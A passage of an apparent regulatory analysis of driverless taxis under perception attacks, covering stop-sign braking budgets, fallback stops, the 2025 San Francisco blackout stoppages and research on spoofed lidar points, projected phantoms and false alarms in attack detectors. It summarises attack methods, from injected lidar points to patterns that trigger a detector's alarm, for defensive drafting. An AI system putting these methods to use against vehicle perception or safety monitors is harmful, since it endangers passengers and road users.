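The taxi travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and needs 24 m to stop at 4 m/s². Of the 60 m at which the sign becomes visible, 36 m remain. The taxi covers them in 2.6 s, in which it reads its sensors about 25 times. Other speeds and decelerations change the result considerably:

| Speed | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Time left if the sign is visible from 60 m | Sensor readings |
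|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m/s² | 9 m | 6.2 s | 61 |
| 50 km/h | 2.4 m/s² | 40 m | 1.4 s | 14 |
| 50 km/h | 4 m/s² | 24 m | 2.6 s | 25 |
| 50 km/h | 7.5 m/s² | 13 m | 3.4 s | 33 |
| 108 km/h | 4 m/s² | 112.5 m | None | None |
| 108 km/h | 7.5 m/s² | 60 m | None | None |

Detection, confirmation and the build-up of the brakes all have to fit into the 2.6 s. If the deceleration rises by 5 m/s³, the EU's limit for vehicles with standing passengers, it takes 0.8 s to reach 4 m/s². Because the taxi is already slowing during that time, the build-up adds only as much distance as about 0.4 s at full speed. That leaves 2.2 s for detection and confirmation. A drafter could set T, the longest acceptable detection delay, at 1.5 s and leave 0.7 s for confirmation. The map check takes half a second, so it would easily meet the limit on detection.

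The calculation assumes that the taxi may stop level with the sign. If the stop line is 5 m before the sign, the taxi has 0.36 s less time. The taxi may also be unable to brake at 4 m/s² on wet or icy roads. The manufacturer should therefore repeat the calculation for the worst conditions in the ODD, and the taxi should drive more slowly in those conditions.

The taxi can gain time by slowing down before it is sure. Suppose it brakes at 2 m/s² from the first alarm, 53 m before the sign, until it reaches 30 km/h. It is then 22 m from the sign and needs about 9 m to stop. Ignoring the time the brakes take to build up, it has 4.4 s after the alarm to take a second look before it must commit to a stop, more than double the 2.1 s it would have if it continued at 50 km/h.

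At 108 km/h, or 30 m/s, the vehicle needs 112.5 m to stop at 4 m/s², almost twice the distance at which it can see the sign. Even if it braked at first sight, it would pass the sign at 74 km/h. At 7.5 m/s² it could just stop in time, but only if detection and brake build-up took no time. To have the same 2.6 s as the taxi before it must brake at 4 m/s², it would have to see the sign from 190 m. If sight is limited to 60 m and the total delay is one second, the formula from *Perception Simplex* gives a maximum speed of 66 km/h at 4 m/s².

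Stop signs are rare on such fast roads, and an altered speed-limit sign is a more likely problem. Slowing from 108 to 60 km/h takes 78 m, so the vehicle would still be speeding for at least 18 m beyond the sign. Speeding for that distance may be tolerable even if running a stop sign is not. A drafter should therefore link T to the point by which the vehicle must have reached state S, rather than use one value for every road.

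A better map helps at high speed because it shows where a sign should be long before the sign comes into view. The vehicle can slow down in advance, so the time budget no longer depends on the camera's range.

### How controllers respond to false perception

The time budget assumes the vehicle brakes once and keeps braking. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) examined what happens when the data changes while a controller is responding to it. They simulated two common functions, automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, in six types of traffic. They altered the list of objects the controllers received instead of recreating physical attacks. Real vehicles briefly vanished, phantom ones appeared and distances were wrong.

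When the vehicle ahead disappeared for more than 0.4 s on a highway, 27.3 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and restarted its assessment, which delayed braking by 0.6 s on average. The same delay would use up almost a quarter of the taxi's 2.6 s. Phantom vehicles triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of highway runs, and most of those phantoms lasted less than 0.3 s. When an object flickered from one frame to the next, the car repeatedly braked and accelerated in about half of the runs.

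Ganiuly and colleagues then added three safeguards to the controllers without changing the perception system:

| Safeguard | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking only after an obstacle has appeared in three successive frames | 63.7 per cent fewer false emergency stops |
| A limit on how quickly the braking force can change | Repeated braking stopped in 78.5 per cent of affected runs |
| A lower speed when perception becomes unstable | Highway collisions after vanishing vehicles fell from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent, while travel time rose by 6.8 per cent |

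With all three safeguards active, collisions fell by 68.9 per cent and false emergency braking by 54.1 per cent. A three-frame persistence check would delay the taxi's response by 0.3 s, or about 4 m of travel. That delay is acceptable at a stop sign the taxi can see from 60 m, but perhaps not when a child runs into the road. The check should therefore apply to the attack alarm but not to ordinary emergency braking if an independent sensor confirms the obstacle.

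The exact percentages may be unreliable because the figures for the runs without attacks are inconsistent. Emergency braking was supposed to start when a collision was less than 1.2 s away. Ganiuly and colleagues report that it occurred in 6.1 per cent of those runs, but also that the shortest time to collision was 1.6 s, which should not have triggered it. The direction of the results is still plausible, and slowing down when perception becomes unstable is the safeguard most relevant to a stop sign that the camera detects only intermittently.

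A vehicle can also adjust the strength of its response to its level of suspicion. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a system called RAIL that calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 from three signs of trouble. They are a mismatch between planned and actual steering, a short time to collision and unusual lidar data. If the score exceeds 0.3, RAIL selects a protective action, such as a speed cap, stronger braking or a limit on steering, and blends it with the original command:

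applied command = (1 − α) × original command + α × protective command

The weight α grows with the risk, so a small suspicion changes the driving only slightly. A human can take over at any time.

In one test, Wasif and colleagues placed a false lidar object 4 m ahead of a simulated car for 5 s at a time, every 30 s. RAIL reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in 80 per cent of runs, and a human had to take over in 3 per cent. Attacks led to a collision or road departure in 11 per cent. The best of three other learned driving systems reached its destination safely in 77 per cent of runs, a human had to take over in 17 per cent, and attacks succeeded in 20 per cent.

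These results support a graded response, but a drafter should not copy RAIL's settings. With the published weights, unusual lidar data can raise the score only to the threshold of 0.3, so it cannot trigger a response unless another sign of trouble adds to the score. An attack that hides a stop sign might produce none of the three signs. The test also counted only collisions and road departures as successful attacks, so a car that stopped for the false object would have passed. Even without attacks, RAIL averaged 0.75 collisions or lane departures per run, far too many for a public road, compared with 0.03 for a human expert.

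### Driving on when the altered sign is still there

Suppose the taxi has performed an MRM and stopped before the junction, and the stickers are still on the sign. EU law lets it leave the MRC only once the cause of the manoeuvre is "no longer present". If the cause is the altered sign, the taxi has to wait until someone cleans or replaces the sign. If the cause is the taxi's uncertainty about the sign, an operator can resolve it by looking at a picture of the sign. The second reading makes more sense in practice, but the regulation leaves both open, so drafters should specify which one applies.

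The EU's rule for crashes is better worded. After an accident, the ADS may resume normal operation once an operator or self-checks have confirmed that the vehicle is in a safe operational state, even if the cause of the accident remains. The same test for perception attacks would let the taxi continue if it can drive safely despite the stickers. The European Commission's 2026 rules for valet parking already allow a vehicle to continue after an apparent exit from its ODD, but they do not apply to taxis on public roads.

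Self-checks are not enough if they use the camera under attack. An attacker who projects a pattern onto the sign can switch the projector off while the taxi checks and on again when it moves. A rule should require confirmation from an operator or from a source outside the attacker's control, such as a recently updated map. The taxi should then follow the confirmed meaning until it has passed the sign, whatever the camera detects.

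EU law gives the remote operator suitable powers for this. While the taxi is stationary, the operator can confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes, such as stopping at the line, giving way and crossing. After an MRM, the operator can also ask the ADS to move the taxi to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. This is useful if the taxi is blocking a lane or a fixed laser is shining into its camera, but it is poorly suited to crossing a junction, because travelling 15 m at that speed would take 9 s.

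The UN also hasn't settled how much human involvement a restart needs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British paper of September 2026 discusses whether an ADS feature should be deactivated after a mitigated risk condition, and what the resulting duties to report and record data should be. If deactivation became mandatory, someone would have to reactivate a driverless taxi after every such stop, even if the alarm had cleared by itself. A drafter can reduce the problem by reserving the MRM for when the taxi cannot continue safely, and by letting the taxi treat a doubtful but mapped stop sign as an ordinary one.

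Many of the fleet's 1,000 taxis may pass the same sign before anyone repairs it. Once an operator has confirmed what the sign means, the fleet can store the answer with the sign's position, so that later taxis stop at the line and drive on without consulting an operator again. The entry should expire after a fixed period or when the road authority reports a repair, because the stored answer may be wrong once the sign has changed.

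## What unnecessary stops cost

When a driverless taxi stops unnecessarily, another car may run into it as it brakes. Its passengers are at risk while it stands in a lane with moving traffic. It can block other road users and emergency services, and the manoeuvre itself can injure someone. Treating every stop as equally harmful would mislead a drafter, because the risk of a rear-end crash depends mostly on how hard the taxi brakes, while the harm from blocking the road depends mostly on how long it stands there.

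### Sudden braking

Drivers have reported thousands of cases of Teslas braking for no reason. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into this "phantom braking", in which a car that is controlling its own speed, for example with adaptive cruise control, slows down although the lane ahead is empty. The investigation closed on 29 June 2026. It covered 695,000 cars, and in a typical incident the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, according to NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). A loss of 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², slightly below the EU's aim of 4 m/s² for a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM).

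After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports and identified no collisions. If each report describes one event and drivers would have reported any collision, the true rate is probably below one collision in 8,600 events. However, the cars did not come to a complete stop, and the drivers typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, which nobody can do in a driverless taxi. The investigation therefore supports slowing down briefly as a first response to an alarm, but provides little evidence about the risk of a full stop.

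NHTSA closed the investigation partly because the gap between the cars and the vehicles behind them did not shrink enough to cause a collision. The agency says the closure is not a finding that the cars have no safety defect, and that it may take further action.

Many of the complaints described sunny days with shadows on the road. Some of the data also fit Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. But complaints are a weak measure of how often cars brake needlessly, because they also rose around the time of a recall and news coverage. A drafter should ask for logs of braking events instead.

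The taxi's deceleration matters a great deal. Suppose a driver follows at the same speed, reacts 1.5 s after the taxi starts to brake and then brakes at 7 m/s².

| Speed of both vehicles | Taxi's deceleration | Gap the driver behind needs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 4 m/s² | 10.5 m (0.8 s) |
| 50 km/h | 7.5 m/s² | 22 m (1.6 s) |
| 108 km/h | 4 m/s² | 10.5 m (0.4 s) |
| 108 km/h | 7.5 m/s² | 49 m (1.6 s) |

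If the taxi brakes at 4 m/s², the driver behind can brake harder and make up for reacting late, so the necessary gap is the same at both speeds. The driver cannot do this if the taxi brakes at 7.5 m/s². A driver following one second (14 m) behind at 50 km/h stops in time if the taxi brakes gently but hits it at about 38 km/h if it brakes hard.

Gentle braking doesn't protect the taxi from inattentive drivers. At 50 km/h, a following driver who reacts after 3 s needs a gap of 31 m to avoid a collision, even if the taxi brakes at 4 m/s². A taxi that can measure the distance to the vehicle behind should use that distance to decide how hard to brake, at least when the only reason for stopping is a suspicious sign.

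### Standing in a live lane

Once the taxi has stopped, the danger comes from drivers who do not expect a stationary car. A driver who takes 1.5 s to react needs 35 m to stop from 50 km/h and 109 m from 108 km/h. If a bend hides the taxi until the driver is 60 m away, a driver going 50 km/h stops with 25 m to spare, but one going 108 km/h hits the taxi at about 95 km/h.

The risk also grows the longer the taxi stays stopped. In a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, 20 drivers approach it in two minutes and 200 in 20 minutes. On a city street, the first few cars to queue behind the taxi shield it, and the danger moves to the end of the queue. On a multi-lane road, drivers may keep changing lanes at the last moment, so the stopped taxi surprises each new driver.

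The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that it tells passengers to stay seated with their seat belts fastened if the car cannot proceed, although they may leave if they choose. This advice is sensible on a quiet street, but in the middle lane of a fast road, passengers risk a collision if they stay and have to walk through traffic if they leave. A requirement should therefore treat such a stop as a failure to reach a safe state if the taxi could have avoided it.

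A stationary taxi also cannot drive away from danger. Sherman Watson, a San Francisco passenger, described being trapped in an immobilised Waymo for about 10 minutes in May 2026 while two vandals attacked it and shattered its windscreen (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). Watson could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. This is one person's account, but the same could happen to passengers after any fallback stop.

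### Blocked traffic

The delay from a blocked lane grows much faster than the length of the stop. Suppose the taxi blocks the only lane for T minutes, q vehicles arrive per minute, and s vehicles per minute can pass once the lane is clear. A queue builds up during the stop and takes more time to dissolve afterwards. The total delay, added up over all the vehicles, is

delay = q·s·T² / (2(s − q))

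If 10 vehicles arrive each minute on a road that can carry 30, a two-minute stop delays traffic by a total of 30 vehicle-minutes. A 20-minute stop causes 3,000 vehicle-minutes of delay, or 50 vehicle-hours, because delay rises with the square of the stop's duration. If 25 vehicles arrive each minute instead of 10, the two-minute stop causes 300 vehicle-minutes of delay. The formula gives no finite delay once arrivals reach the road's capacity.

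The formula overstates the effect of very long blockages, because drivers turn round or find another way, though not all of them can. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a video, posted in May 2026, of a woman stuck behind two Waymos at a traffic light for 50 minutes. She sat through ten green lights before she called 911, so the stop also took up an emergency dispatcher's time.

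By contrast, the fallback recommended for the example taxi at a mapped stop sign causes only a short delay. If the map is wrong and the taxi stops needlessly, waits two seconds and accelerates at 2 m/s², it loses about seven seconds. Drafters may reduce the disruption from unnecessary stops more by limiting how long each stop lasts than by making stops slightly rarer.

### The power cut of December 2025

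On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark, leaving many driverless cars uncertain at once. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote operator before proceeding, and wait for a reply. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

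The cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests to the operators began to far exceed their usual number, and the operators took longer to answer. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited and added to the congestion, which can itself lead to more requests. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The cars were about as uncertain at a dark signal at 6 pm as at 1 pm, but their uncertainty caused far more disruption at 6 pm because the operators were overloaded.

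Waymo reports that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Even if every vehicle had driven for all 11 hours, that would be one stop for every 5.7 hours of driving. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car continuing by itself, and staff had to collect the rest. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that only a manual review could show whether each car really needed help.

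The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 vehicles were in the area. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had per vehicle. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can work out the total delay.

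Fortune (2025) reports that the safety researcher Philip Koopman called the stoppage an "operational management failure", not a software failure. This fits Waymo's account, in which the cars behaved as designed. Vehicles can therefore meet every requirement for their detectors and brakes and still block city streets if too few people are available to respond when they stop.

### Delayed ambulances and fire engines

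City records show the effect on emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents with automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The fire department recorded three cases in which Waymos affected its work:

- A Waymo blocked the way to the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it so that more units could arrive.
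- A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call. Staff rang Waymo's hotline at 5:28 pm and again at 5:55 pm, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo blocked a unit on its way to another fire. A dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city had first warned the operators of automated vehicles to avoid the area.

Seven incidents blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. The calls took up the time of people who were also dealing with other emergencies, on a day when 911 calls were about 40 per cent above average.

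SFMTA says the records probably leave out many incidents because staff put their main duties first. It documented at least four cases in which first responders moved a Waymo, while the company knew of two. But the power cut also delayed traffic by itself, and SFMTA acknowledges that those delays are hard to separate from the ones the stranded vehicles caused. The 40-minute ambulance delay is more informative than any total because the records show which vehicle caused it.

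Most of the 42 reports came after Waymo had suspended its service, with a peak between 6 and 8 pm. Suspending the service prevents new trips but does not clear stopped vehicles from the roads. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that some robotaxis also blocked others, so operators may have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each vehicle separately.

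### The gridlock of July 2026

The fireworks on 4 July 2026 led to another mass stoppage in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of stranded Waymos and no injuries. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show, while others stopped in travel lanes and trapped shuttle buses.

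Barmann (2026) reports in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that Waymo confirmed some of its cars ran out of battery and needed towing, but did not say how many. Traffic was slow anyway, and by 9 pm, 66 per cent of Uber's drivers in the Presidio, the park near the fireworks, were driving at 10 mph or less. Uber, which competes with Waymo, blames it for blocking important roads, but a city supervisor called the stalled cars only one part of the problem.

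| | 20 December 2025 | 4 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 829 in the area, with 1,593 stops of two minutes or more | Dozens |
| Duration | Individual delays of about 40 minutes to an ambulance and a transit vehicle | Some cars still for up to 20 minutes, and several hours to clear the jam |
| Cause | A backlog of requests to remote operators at dark traffic lights | Crowds and heavy traffic, then empty batteries in some cars |

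The July durations are less certain because they come from *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026), which relies largely on news reports and social media. The empty batteries still matter to drafters. A car that stops because it is uncertain can usually continue once it gets an answer, but a car without power has to wait for a tow truck. The fallback should therefore reserve energy for leaving the lane later.

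False alarms from attack detectors could cause similar stoppages, although neither event involved an attacker or began with such an alarm. Low sun, an outdated map or a faulty update could set off false alarms in hundreds of taxis in the same hour, and all of them would need the same few operators. After the power cut, Waymo introduced internal alerts for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as without power, so that its cars send fewer requests. A fleet with attack detectors needs something similar for false alarms with a common cause.

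### Harm from the manoeuvre itself

Even a justified stop can injure someone if the vehicle carries it out badly. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), leaving her critically injured.

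In its recall notice to NHTSA, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. The car had needed to stop, but because of this error it then moved again unnecessarily, pulling over to get out of traffic.

The CPUC suspended Cruise's permit and accused the company of a cover-up, according to OccupySF's *‘Stuck and Confused’ Waymo Robotaxis Snarl San Francisco Traffic During Massive Blackout*. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate found that employees had shown regulators a video of the crash without pointing out that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. A report that records only the collision and where the vehicle stopped can omit the worst part of an event, so a rule should require reports to include the vehicle's full path between those two points.

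The case also shows a danger in requiring a stop in the "safest possible place", as EU law does. A designer could read this as a reason to keep the taxi moving until it has left the lane. After a collision or possible contact with a person, the taxi should stay where it is until an operator or a suitable sensor has confirmed that nobody is underneath or beside it.

A low speed limit would not be enough. The EU allows up to 6 km/h when a remote operator has a taxi moved after an MRM, and at that speed the taxi would cover the same 6 m in less than four seconds. A perception attack adds to the problem because the camera that should check for people may be giving false information.

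### Where the taxi stops

The best place to stop depends on the road, since leaving the lane reduces some harms and increases others.

| Stopping place | Main harm | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside in a city | The taxi may hit a cyclist or pedestrian on the way there | Unreliable perception to the side and rear |
| City lane that others can pass | A short delay and risky overtaking | Heavy traffic, a long stop |
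| Only lane in one direction | Blocked traffic, including emergency vehicles | No other route, a long stop |
| Junction or railway crossing | Crashes from the side and blocked traffic in several directions | Poor visibility, other vehicles that cannot stop |
| Lane of a fast road | A severe rear-end crash | Speed, darkness, bends |
| Shoulder of a fast road | Passengers close to fast traffic | A narrow shoulder |

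On a city street at 50 km/h, the main concern is usually how long the taxi blocks the lane. On a fast road, even a short stop can be deadly, so it may be safer for the taxi to continue at reduced speed to the next exit or lay-by if its remaining sensors can still follow the lane and detect obstacles. It must still drive fast enough not to become an obstacle itself.

A street outside a fire station is a bad place for a long stop even if traffic is light. The taxi's map could list such streets, hospital entrances and important bus routes, as well as the junctions and crossings where a stop does not count as reaching state S. Cities know these places better than manufacturers do and can update the list when they close a road.

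### Reporting stops in unsafe places

A regulator can estimate the harm from unnecessary stops only if operators report enough about each one. The draft UN rules did not require a report when a vehicle stopped in an unsafe place or, according to SAE's April 2026 submission as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, when conflicts occurred during the stop. A taxi that stopped in the middle lane of a motorway would therefore count as having stopped successfully. SAE proposed revising item 2 of Annex 3, which covers an ADS that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs one. Before relying on Regulation No. 185 for data about stops, it is worth checking whether the adopted version of item 2 requires these reports.

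The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. This includes long blockages but excludes sudden stops that end after 30 seconds, which can cause rear-end crashes. The count also does not separate harmless stops from dangerous ones.

Waymo treats its regular stoppage reports as confidential and disclosed the December total voluntarily. SFMTA wants the number, duration and location of all such stops to be public so that cities can plan for emergencies. It also asks for emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows.

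For perception attacks, a useful report would cover every fallback stop, however short. It should state where the taxi stopped and for how long, how hard it braked, how close the vehicle behind was, what triggered the alarm, and whether the taxi moved again before someone cleared it. The taxi already measures most of this, so reporting it would take little extra work.

### What a drafter can estimate per stop

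With such records, a manufacturer can estimate each stop's risk of a rear-end crash from the deceleration and the gaps to following vehicles. The danger of standing in a live lane is better expressed per minute and by road type. The manufacturer can calculate the delay to other drivers from the stop's duration and the traffic volume, as long as stops do not affect one another.

The harm from delaying an ambulance is harder to express this way. San Francisco's fire department recorded three affected responses on a day with 1,593 long stops, but this ratio does not apply to an ordinary day, since the power cut raised both the number of emergencies and the number of stranded cars. An average would also be of little use, because a 40-minute delay may make no difference to one patient and kill another.

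A fixed estimate of delay per stop does not work for mass stoppages, because each taxi may wait longer when many stop at once. Suppose 300 of the fleet's 1,000 taxis stop within a few minutes. If 20 operators each need one minute per taxi, the last taxi waits 15 minutes. By the formula above, a 15-minute stop causes about 56 times as much delay as a two-minute stop, even without counting the extra delay when queues behind different taxis merge. The same 300 stops spread over a month would hardly be noticeable.

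An hourly limit on unnecessary stops treats both cases alike. A drafter should therefore also limit how many taxis may stand in live lanes at once and how long each may wait for an operator. Those limits would also help against deliberate stoppages, because someone who alters several signs on a busy route could create the same backlog.

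## Attackers who set off the fallback on purpose

To block a street with driverless taxis, an attacker only has to cause something that looks like an attack to the taxis' detectors, and the taxis may still perceive the street correctly. This is easier than making the example taxi run a stop sign, which requires a pattern that hides the sign or gives it a suitable wrong label in most images.

Attackers can stop a vehicle by making it perceive something that isn't there, by placing a harmless object where cautious planning software will stop for it, or by setting off the attack detector. Only stops triggered by the detector result from a detect-and-fall-back requirement. A vehicle without a detector can still brake for a phantom car or wait beside a cardboard box, so a drafter should not count those weaknesses against the requirement.

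### Obstacles and signs that are not there

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, studied how false lidar points could make Apollo, Baidu's driving software, detect obstacles that weren't there. They took 300 lidar readings from a drive in Sunnyvale, California, and added up to 60 false points to each, the most their laser equipment could reliably inject. With 60 points, Apollo detected a nonexistent vehicle 2 to 8 m ahead in about 75 per cent of the readings. False points computed for one reading also worked, on average, in more than 75 per cent of the next 15 readings, which cover about 1.5 s.

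The researchers then replayed the successful attacks in Apollo's simulator:

- In the emergency-brake attack, a false obstacle appeared in front of a moving car. The car's speed fell from 43 km/h to zero within a second.
- In the freezing attack, the obstacle appeared while the car waited at a red light. The car stayed where it was after the light turned green, because Apollo does not steer around a stationary obstacle that close.

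The simulator had no physics engine, so the car did exactly what the software planned. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires a deceleration of about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. A real car would have braked hard but taken longer to stop. Cao and colleagues did not test the attack on a road, where someone would have to keep a laser aimed at a moving lidar. Aiming at a stationary car is easier, and freezing one could block a junction for as long as the attack lasts.

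Attacks on cameras need less precise aim. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, showed flat images of objects to a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance camera, and both systems treated them as real. These images, called phantoms, can come from a projector or an advertisement on a digital billboard. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarises a press article on the work, a phantom lasting 0.42 s was enough to fool the Tesla, and one lasting 0.125 s was enough to fool the Mobileye. The example taxi would read its camera about four times in 0.42 s, so the phantom could pass a check that requires an object to appear in three successive frames.

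A phantom can also be printed, so the attacker does not have to be present. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a false traffic sign hidden in a printed advertisement, for example on the back of a bus. A Mobileye 630 PRO classified the false sign as real. The paper also shows that such errors happen without an attacker, since a Tesla had classified a Burger King sign as a stop sign.

These tests used driver-assistance systems and software that are several years old, so the success rates are weak evidence of how a current robotaxi would respond. More recent work confirms the weakness in other systems. In 2025 simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, phantom vehicles often triggered emergency braking. No car hit anything as a result, but in 38.7 per cent of the affected runs the headway fell below 1.2 s immediately afterwards.

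Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, tested an off-the-shelf driving system on a military-style autonomous vehicle. With technical support from the vendor, they put malware into its lidar, then activated it with a light signal from about 30 m away. When the malware cut off the lidar data, the vehicle made an emergency stop that looked just like an ordinary fault. When it added phantom obstacles, the vehicle swerved and abandoned its mission. The cameras worked normally throughout but prevented neither outcome. The attack requires prior access to the sensor's software, so it is not a perception attack as defined earlier, but it shows that an attacker can exploit a fallback that works as designed.

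### Planning that stops for harmless objects

A vehicle can perceive everything correctly and still stop for no good reason. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for such cases in three planning programs from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. Their tool, PlanFuzz, works as follows:

1. It starts from a recorded or simulated traffic situation in which the software decides to drive on.
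2. It adds everyday objects, such as boxes, parked bicycles or other cars, only in places where they should not change that decision. An object directly ahead does not count, because stopping for it is right.
3. It measures how close the software is to giving up its decision and moves the objects to bring it closer.
4. If the software gives up, PlanFuzz reports a vulnerability.

PlanFuzz found nine vulnerabilities. Seven could make the vehicle stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

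In one simulation, a car running Autoware stopped in a clear lane about 10 m before two cardboard boxes that stood outside the lane, one on each side. It was still there half an hour later because Autoware required 1.2 m of free space on either side of the car, which is more than many lanes have. In another simulation, Apollo waited indefinitely at an empty junction because it mistook bicycles parked beside the road for traffic with right of way.

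Wan and colleagues also manually drove a car past a box and a bin next to a marked lane in a car park, then ran Autoware on the recorded data. Autoware detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. An attack detector would not have helped, because the sensor data was accurate and nobody had disguised the objects.

The software versions are old, but the cause is hard to remove. Wan and colleagues attribute only one of the nine vulnerabilities to a probable programming error. The other eight come from cautious settings, and relaxing them could make the vehicle pass too close to a person. A detect-and-fall-back requirement could make the problem worse if a manufacturer meets it by widening margins wherever perception seems doubtful.

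### Setting off the detector itself

Researchers have studied attacks on detectors mostly with still images. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes an overconfidence attack, which makes a wrong answer look reliable, from an underconfidence attack, which makes sound answers look unreliable so that people or software disregard them. The paper tests only overconfidence attacks. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) credits Galil and El-Yaniv with the first attack that gets correctly labelled images rejected. The attack leaves the label unchanged, so the label still looks right to a user.

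*HALO* (2025) presents attacks on detectors of unusual images that can make an unusual image look normal or a normal one look unusual. If the detector relies on how evenly the network spreads its scores over the classes, the attacker can cause a false alarm by evening out the scores. This is easier than changing the label, which requires a particular wrong class to score highest. Chen and colleagues' result for handwritten digits also suggests that causing false alarms takes little effort, since a twentieth of the permitted change was enough to get almost any image rejected.

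All these attackers could change the digital image directly. On a road, printing, distance and light would weaken their patterns, as happened with the sticker attacks on real cars. But a distorted pattern may still disturb the detector, which helps an attacker who wants to set off an alarm.

The way researchers score detectors hides the problem. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) guarantees that the system either finds an object or raises an alarm, whatever the attacker does. An alarm therefore always counts as a success, even when the attacker meant to cause it. After an alarm, the system gives no output for the image. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could then hand control back to its driver, but this wouldn't work in a driverless taxi.

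Attackers may also be able to set off alarms based on confidence. In *WIP*, a 2021 workshop paper, Liang, Jiao and colleagues simulated a car whose lane-keeping software could be misled by a patch on the road. The software's confidence in the lane lines dropped before the car began to drift, and stayed nearly stable when an attack failed, so they propose using the drop as an alarm signal. They did not try patches designed only to lower confidence. Such a patch would not have to steer the car, so it is probably easier to make than the one they tested.

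A false alarm rate measured in ordinary traffic does not limit how often an attacker can trigger the fallback. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on radio networks, points out that the best existing guarantees for imperfect safety monitors assume that errors are random and that their rate has been measured. Neither assumption holds when an attacker causes the errors. The paper reports no known earlier work on attackers who corrupt the inputs of the monitor that decides when to switch to a backup controller. As of October 2026, a drafter therefore can't rely on published rates for induced alarms in a moving vehicle.

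An attacker gains almost nothing by tampering with a stop sign that is on the example taxi's map, because the taxi follows the map and stops there anyway. The check of a sign's shape is more exposed, because an attacker could set it off with an octagonal plate on an open road where the map shows no sign. The taxi should therefore slow down for an unmapped plate, and stop only if other evidence supports the alarm.

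### Cones, mass bookings and a man with eggs

The best-known induced stops needed no technical skill. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless Waymo and Cruise cars, which stayed stopped until somebody removed the cone. The sensors correctly detected an object on the bonnet. The activists exploited the cars' cautious planning and the fact that nobody in the car could get out and remove the cone.

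In 2025, about 50 people in San Francisco ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street at the same time, as a prank. They exploited the booking system, which a limit on how many taxis the operator sends to one street would have prevented but no requirement for perception or fallback would have.

In a more aggressive case, a man in Denver trapped Waymos so that they could not pull away and threw cartons of eggs at them, according to the police and the company. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes a November 2026 press report of their account. Being held in place is the frightening part for passengers, as the attack on a stationary Waymo in San Francisco showed in May.

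People have stopped robotaxis on purpose for protest, amusement and harassment. Wan and colleagues add other possible motives, such as harming a competitor or paralysing traffic for political or financial ends. None of the known cases involved an attack detector, and people who can stop a car with a traffic cone have little reason to trigger one.

### Is it easier than standing in the road?

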